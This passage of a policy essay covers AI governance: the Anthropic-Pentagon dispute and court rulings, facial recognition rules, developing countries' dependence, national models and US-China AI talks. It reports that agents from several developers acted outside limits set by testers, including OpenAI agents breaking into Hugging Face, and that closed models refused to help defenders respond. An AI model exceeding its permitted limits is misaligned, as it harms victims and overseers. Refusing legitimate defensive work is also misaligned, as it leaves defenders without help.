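The United States has no federal law like Article 5. Some cities, beginning with San Francisco in 2019, have banned or restricted their own police's use of facial recognition. The White House requires federal agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but exempts national security systems. A supplier's contract therefore became one of the few limits written specifically for the Pentagon's use of AI.

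American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human involvement. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

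Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Officials don't have time to read it all, but a model could combine it into a profile of almost anyone.

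The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January 2026 mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

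On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says this was the first applied to an American company.

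### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

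Judge Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he called it a threat, and that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She added that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

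Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason not to sign a contract with Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did.

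The second statute, passed in 2018, doesn't mention an adversary. It covers people who "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense, so that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the military needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

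Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the other verbs on the list showed that Congress meant deceptive acts, and that the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforces the terms of its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly contrasts the majority's use of a dictionary with Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now use a law against foreign espionage to coerce ordinary suppliers.

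The rulings conflict less over the statutes than the headlines suggested. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. The rulings conflict over the government's motive. Judge Lin thought the government was retaliating against a critic, while the majority in Washington thought it was excluding a company that had refused an essential term. Both explanations may be partly true. The refused term explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the president also told the housing finance regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs to stop using Claude.

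Both rulings remain in effect, so the Pentagon may still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

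The dispute is hard to reconcile with Kawaguchi's description of the American approach as trust in markets and self-regulation, because the government treated the result of Anthropic's self-regulation as a security risk.

### Control by whom, and over what

Both sides in this dispute wanted human control of AI. Anthropic wanted a person involved in each decision to kill, while the Pentagon wanted no company to be able to restrict a commander's use of a weapon. Each side had a valid objection to the other's position. A private company is poorly placed to protect the public's rights, because voters can't remove its managers and it can change its terms at any time. Anthropic's terms also protected only Americans from mass surveillance. But "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the officials who wanted that term also influence what the law allows.

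At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This concern about technical alignment is reasonable for any army. But solving the problem would not protect citizens from the government, because a perfectly obedient model would be a better tool for mass surveillance than an unreliable one.

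Human review of an AI system's output protects people mainly from the system's mistakes. A careful officer may notice when facial recognition wrongly matches a passer-by with a murderer, but has nothing to correct when it accurately identifies everyone at a peaceful protest. Preventing that use requires someone who can refuse the police, such as a judge, or a law that forbids the search. The EU requires both human review and independent approval for live facial recognition, while China's 2025 rules do not require independent approval.

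Rules on human control protect every government, as a shutdown switch does, so they are not evidence that a government wants to limit its own use of AI. The same is true of promises about weapons, such as the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### If every state exempts its security services

Exemptions for armies and intelligence services are generally weak evidence of how countries' goals in regulating AI differ, because states commonly make them. The EU, China and the United States all keep military AI outside their general rules, and the EU's exemption partly reflects its limited powers.

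They differ more in how they treat the police, and in what people can do when an agency abuses its power.

| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed if necessary for public security | No federal ban; some local limits |
| Prior approval by a judge or independent body | Required, except in emergencies | Not required | No general federal requirement |
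| Military and intelligence use | Outside the AI Act | Outside the facial recognition rules in practice; separate military data rules | Outside the White House's rules for risky AI |
| Courts | National courts, the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights | Can review individual official decisions, but not criminal investigations | Can review most actions, but often defer on national security |
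| Remedies | Complaints, deletion of data, compensation | Complaints, correction of records, compensation for wrongful detention | Court orders, damages, exclusion of evidence |

European remedies can be slow. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, after Russia had left the court's system. The AI Act also lets each member state decide whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that violates the ban may face no penalty under the Act.

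Americans can successfully sue the police over their use of AI even without an AI statute. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. Secret surveillance is much harder to challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a case against a foreign intelligence programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

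In China, Guo Bing could sue a wildlife park, but he could not have brought an ordinary administrative case against police for scanning his face in a criminal investigation. People on the court's list of defaulters can ask the court to correct a mistake, but the judges answer to the same Party as the officials who run the system. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have even less freedom to refuse, because the National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Anthropic has lost one case and won another, and it can still sell its models to the public while its dispute with the government continues in court.

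## Access and dependence as concerns of smaller and developing countries

The Pentagon could tell Anthropic to accept its terms or leave because other American companies also make frontier models. Most governments have no frontier model company at home. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

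A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them through a decision made elsewhere, as foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models did in June 2026. Ordinary software carries the same risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions that India did not recognise. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court.

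Foreign models may also serve local languages badly. Developers usually charge by the token, and Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues at Oxford found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. People who write in languages that need more tokens therefore pay more for the same answer. The answer may also carry assumptions about family, religion or politics from the countries whose texts and workers shaped the model.

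### How dependence differs from catastrophe

Governments that fear dependence on an AI model worry that whoever controls it could withdraw it, raise its price or control its output. A perfectly safe model would remove the fear of catastrophe but not these concerns.

GCSP describes India and much of the developing world as concerned mainly with who gets access to frontier models, and on what conditions. Tanner and colleagues report similar concerns in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments' top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is probably because most governments represent countries without frontier developers. They may still take the risk of catastrophe seriously, since a poor country has reason to ask for help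 however dangerous it thinks AI is.

Some developing countries want a say in AI standards, which cheaper subscriptions would not give them. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council in September that "developing countries cannot be reduced to the role of mere users," according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She objected to receiving standards that her country had little part in writing. The UN panel similarly attributes the gap between countries to differences in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it.

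Fear of losing control of AI and fear of depending on other countries for it can support the same policy. In an interview in 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI had a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, says many countries fear a new technological dependence. He describes African governments that already feel pressure to join the AI race while still building electricity and internet networks. He wants the United States and China to slow down, partly to prevent a loss of control and partly to give other countries time to catch up.

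But the fears conflict over who should have the most powerful systems. Miailhe also says that anyone who builds superintelligence must first be able to contain it and strictly manage who uses it. Containment would exclude most countries, and he adds only that superintelligence must serve everyone.

### India, South Korea and Brazil

| | India | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Trusted AI that reaches many people, with innovation preferred to restraint | Protect people's rights and dignity and make the country more competitive | Protect fundamental rights and democracy and encourage responsible innovation |
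| Main tool | Voluntary guidelines and subsidised computing | One framework law | A bill with duties that depend on risk |
| What is binding | Older laws, and labels on AI-made media | The law itself, with a grace period for fines | Older laws, chiefly on data protection |

India's electronics and IT ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They advise against a separate AI law for now because existing laws already cover many of the risks, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines also list loss of control and malicious use among the risks of AI and propose a national database of AI incidents, but the government has put much more money into access than into safety. The IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion, rents more than 38,000 AI chips to Indian companies and researchers at subsidised rates of under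 a dollar an hour. The programme reduces India's dependence on foreign models, but it relies on foreign hardware, since American companies designed most of the chips.

India's newest binding rules concern content. Since February 2026, platforms have had to make sure realistic AI-made media carries a label and to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order.

That month India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in a series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its non-binding declaration, which includes a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers had promised to set limits for severe risks and to stop if they could not stay within them. In New Delhi they promised to share data on how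 people use AI and to improve their tests in more languages and cultural settings. These promises did not cancel the earlier ones, but India had clearly shifted the summit's focus away from severe risks.

South Korea is a rich country with its own chipmakers and AI laboratories, so its position is very different from India's. Its AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as possible and ensure human oversight. The Act also sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom officials can hold responsible.

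The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least a year. Much of the Act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and small firms. The light penalties fit a government that wants rules in place without slowing down its own companies.

South Korea's fear of dependence is easier to see in its programme for home-grown models. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two in January 2026. One of the two was from Naver, the country's main search company. The ministry ruled that Naver's model was not independent enough because its image encoder used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A borrowed image encoder does not make a model noticeably more dangerous, so the decision makes sense only if independence is a goal in its own right.

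Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill would ban some uses of AI and place duties on high-risk systems. People affected by those systems could ask for an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. The bill would also make developers pay for copyrighted work they use to train commercial models. Since most large developers are foreign, that would send some of their income to Brazilian writers and musicians.

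The Chamber of Deputies must also approve the bill, and it would return to the Senate if the deputies changed it. The Senate vote may explain why GCSP had already counted Brazil by July 2026 among countries with an AI law.

Brazil's data protection law already binds AI companies. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order the next month, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object. A country without a frontier developer can still impose conditions on foreign ones, at least if it has as many users as Brazil. Togo or Laos would find this much harder, because a company could simply leave.

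### National language models as value alignment

A national language model is one that developers build or adapt for a particular country's languages and culture. They usually start by collecting local text, which is scarce for many languages. They then train a new model on it or continue training an existing one, and often change how the model divides words into tokens so that the local language takes less computation to process. Finally, they align the model with values drawn from the country's population by having local people write sample answers or choose between the model's answers, then training it to give the kind of answers those people prefer.

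In *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), South Korean researchers tried to measure language models' "national alignment" with their country, which they divided into social values and common knowledge. For social values, they wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions on public issues and surveyed 6,174 Koreans. A model gets more credit for choosing an answer that more respondents chose. For common knowledge, they wrote 6,000 questions based on Korean textbooks and school-equivalency materials. Only a few of the seven models they tested reached the reference score.

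A Korean model does not always do better on such questions. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 35,030 questions from Korean exams. GPT-4 answered nearly 60 per cent correctly, and HyperCLOVA X, which Naver trained on a large amount of Korean text, about 53 per cent. Most of the exams cover subjects such as engineering, where a bigger model has an advantage, and only about a fifth of the questions depend on Korean culture or law. Models have also improved much since 2024. Still, the result suggests that a government may get good answers in its own language sooner from a foreign company. If so, the case for a national model depends more on control and values than on quality.

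KorNAT's test of values takes its right answers from a survey of Koreans, so its scores would change if Koreans changed their minds, whereas China's content standard tests for official values chosen by the government. But a model that always gives the survey's most popular answer will leave out anyone who disagrees. A national model would protect users from a foreign company's values, but not from their own government's, because the government could use the same training methods to fit the model to its views.

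Many national models also still depend partly on foreign ones. Several versions of SEA-LION, Singapore's state-backed family of models for Southeast Asian languages, used American open weights, and one released in November 2025 uses Alibaba's Qwen. Further training can improve a model's Indonesian or Thai without removing the political slant it learned earlier, so the developers also have to test for that slant.

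Singapore's foreign policy is to position itself between the major powers. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, quotes its AI strategy on remaining a "trusted hub". In 2025 Singapore gathered more than a hundred experts to agree on priorities for technical safety research, but they left out policy research. Yang doubts that technical and policy research can be separated, because people's cultures and politics influence what they count as safe. She finds China's general AI principles close to those of small states, but thinks that values based on the Communist Party's rule cannot be a shared starting point.

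### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out.

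SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three priorities for WAICO: building capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but preventing catastrophe is not among the priorities. Matching suppliers with countries could bring customers to Chinese companies, which have more to supply than companies from other member countries.

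Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa were among the first 29 countries to sign, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also names Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to formally approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

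SESEC's list of the first 37 members of China's organisation does not include the United States, the EU's member states, Japan, India, South Korea or Singapore. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh are also missing, although both complained at the UN in September about who controls AI, so wanting a greater say does not necessarily lead a government to join.

Joining does not necessarily mean adopting Chinese rules either. Brazil signed while its parliament was considering a bill that resembles the EU's law. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. South Korea and India are also members of Pax Silica. Joining both groups is a sensible way for a middle-sized country to avoid depending on either power.

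The benefits to members are uncertain. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Even if these went only to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year on average. SESEC compares the organisation to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad, and asks whether it will be pluralistic or spread Chinese standards in practice. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese systems and buy Chinese equipment could become dependent on China even if they never vote for a Chinese standard.

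### Pakistan's argument about denial of technology

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council that efforts to control the pace of frontier AI development could become a new form of "gatekeeping" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restrict others, existing divides will widen and safety will become a strategy of exclusion. He also argued that a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI, because everyone would bear them.

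Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, quotes a speech in which Pakistan said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". She reads this as a thinly veiled attack on American export controls on advanced chips, or on rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Xi was asking Washington to loosen the chip controls that same week, and Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organisation, so the speech also served Beijing.

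Dar also called human judgement and control over AI the foremost priority, and said that people must be able to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. In November, Pakistan told the Council that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

The reply to Pakistan is that some dangers grow as more people hold the technology. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same September meeting that AI acting outside human control is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). If one developer anywhere releases a model that can help design a pathogen, Pakistan is exposed along with everyone else. Restrictions on such a model therefore also protect the countries that do not have access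 to it.

Nuclear history supports both sides. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict nuclear exports to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither Pakistan nor India signed the treaty, but the group gave India a waiver in 2008 after American lobbying. Pakistanis have good reason to suspect that powerful states bend such rules for their friends. But a network led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan also sold uranium enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which is the kind of spread that export controls are meant to prevent.

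The risk of giving a country access depends on what it wants access to. If a hospital in Lahore uses a model over the internet, the developer can still refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive users, so the added risk is small. If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses that control. Chips are harder to judge, because the same ones can train a model that recognises crop diseases or one that finds flaws in power stations. Dar's case is strongest for letting these countries help write the rules, which gives nobody a new capability.

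Access over the internet is the safest way to share a powerful model, but it is also the easiest to cut off, so it addresses fears of catastrophe fairly well while doing almost nothing to ease fears of dependence. Governments could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing access, for example through a treaty that lets countries keep it during political disputes if they follow agreed safety rules. Such a guarantee would require the United States to give up a means of pressure it has already used.

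### Hugging Face's case against concentrated power

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further than Pakistan. He told the Council, "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). By asymmetry he meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries have far better AI than the rest.

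As evidence, he cited the July attack on his company, in which OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,600 actions. Closed models had refused to help his team respond, so the team used an open Chinese one. He also asked for global standards on disclosing incidents, including a duty to share the full record of an agent's actions.

The attack is good evidence that a closed model is not necessarily contained, and that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for open models in general. Developers of closed models could fix the problem Delangue met by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. His company also makes its money from hosting open models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic make theirs from selling closed ones. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded developers could most easily afford the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic favour.

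Equal access also helps defenders more against some threats than others. When everyone has the same models, a company can find and repair its own software flaws, sometimes within hours, but a health ministry still needs months to test and manufacture a vaccine against a newly designed pathogen. Delangue's argument therefore works better for cyberattacks, which he had experienced, than for biological weapons.

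Cost is a separate argument for open models. Reporting on a UN speech by Yann LeCun, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) argues in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries to rely on. An open model removes the licence fee and the risk that a foreign company will withdraw it. A country still needs electricity and chips to run the model, and the chips are usually made abroad.

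## The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have agreed on a few joint statements about AI since 2023, none of them enforceable. These statements are a different kind of evidence from national laws because they contain only what both governments will accept.

### Before 2026

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China had therefore both acknowledged the dangers of misuse and loss of control almost a year before TC260 published its first framework.

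Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their experts should meet, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, who steered the discussion towards trade. However, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists a broader Chinese delegation that included the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries.

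The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). It quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

The one concrete step that followed the talks came in Peru in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than their statement. Under the leaders' wording, an AI system could still analyse radar data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US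 China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this round of diplomacy modest.

Three months later, at a summit in Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security. The statement had little to do with catastrophic risk, so a signature on it is weak evidence of concern about that risk. The signatures therefore don't show that China cared more about AI safety in 2025 than Britain, which had hosted the first summit on the subject.

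### Two accounts of each meeting in 2026

American and Chinese officials met four times in 2026 in talks that covered AI, and they often described the results differently.

| Meeting | What American officials said | What Chinese officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two sides would set up a protocol to keep the best models from terrorists and other rogue actors | The leaders agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI |
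| New York, 20 September | The US proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents | The two sides discussed issues relating to AI |
| Washington, 24–25 September | The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to a channel for incidents | The two countries set up an "AI Dialogue" and agreed to a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

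When Trump visited Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that he was right to discuss AI, because it can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, "whether a model is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen". Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the planned AI talks were one of the visit's three most important achievements. He named an enemy in his protocol, whereas the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of making AI serve "the progress of human civilisation" (translation in Malay Mail, 2026).

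China was sometimes the vaguer side, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, it announced the dialogue officially while the White House had confirmed it only informally, through remarks by Trump and Bessent. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither side signed anything on AI in Beijing.

In New York, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua's account of the talks mentioned AI but not the American proposal. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but officials had met in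 Geneva two years earlier.

### The Security Council and the Washington summit

On 23 September, three days after the New York talks, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

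Amodei's first step would be easy partly because it would change little. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already prohibits them from making biological weapons, with or without AI. The convention has no inspectors, so the second step of his plan is the hard one. The two governments skipped both steps and went straight to alerts, but only between themselves rather than among all countries.

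Xi arrived at the White House the next day and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July, so the statement is better evidence of a settled Chinese position than of a response to the UN, although Roytburg presents it as an echo of the speakers at the Security Council. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks added that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

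Both governments then published lists of results. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange is due in November. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes passages from the fact sheet that match the Chinese ones almost word for word, except that they refer to "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text has "AI". Sentences this similar must come from a negotiated text, so they are the best evidence of what the two governments agreed to in 2026.

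The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Xinhua's list doesn't use the term. The difference may reflect only Trump's preference for the name. But Trump told American regulators to define the term, and if they defined it more narrowly than AI, the two governments would have promised to warn each other about different sets of incidents.

### How the incident channel might work

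Under Bessent's proposal, the United States and China would tell each other about any AI incident serious enough to affect national security. He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

The main purpose of the talks would be to prevent a misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that one country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other. This danger became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI that acted outside the limits their developers or testers had set, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

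If those agents had instead broken into the network of a Chinese port, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American servers and had to guess whether it came from a company's accident, a criminal or the National Security Agency. A prompt message from Washington explaining that a test had gone wrong might have kept Beijing from retaliating.

Beijing might not believe the message, because a government caught running a secret operation would also have reason to call it an accident. Evidence would help, such as the record of the agents' actions that Delangue of Hugging Face wants companies to disclose. But a full record might show Chinese hackers how the agents got in.

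The two countries have not settled what would trigger a warning or who would receive it. The White House's fact sheet does not define an incident. Bessent later said the talks had covered AI agents that escape control, and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological threats, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. These could be the first two triggers, but each needs a threshold. Officials would soon ignore the warnings if every misbehaving agent counted, but a warning would often come too late if it required casualties.

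The channel would not cover cyberattacks by the two governments themselves, because neither would send a notice about an operation it had ordered.

Choosing who should receive a notice is also difficult, because Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng oversees economic policy, and neither is the natural person to call urgently about a runaway agent. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS as saying that the governments should name the responsible departments, specify which incidents require a notice, and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo also wants clear conditions for making contact. Both scholars are asking for more detail than either government has announced.

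Separately from these talks, the American and Chinese militaries have agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI-run cyberattack on a naval base could fall under either the talks or the military channel, and officials on each side could assume that the other channel was handling it.

Governments also have to learn of an incident before they can report it. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. No general federal law requires an American AI developer to tell the federal government that one of its models has escaped. California requires reports of some incidents, but they go to a state office. A working channel might therefore require new domestic reporting duties, at least in the United States, where the administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with developers.

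A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent. The two countries, which already had a hotline, agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They did not have to trust each other's intentions, because neither wanted to start a nuclear war by accident. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, although they are harder to define than nuclear explosions.

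The record of Chinese-American hotlines is less encouraging. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has also suspended military talks to show displeasure over Taiwan. If it treated the AI channel the same way, the channel would fail in the kind of crisis the two governments need it for.

A week after both governments announced the channel, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and expected Beijing to agree. The two governments had probably agreed to have a channel and left its rules for later. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group was more optimistic after the New York talks, telling the Associated Press that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow.

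### Shenzhen and military decisions

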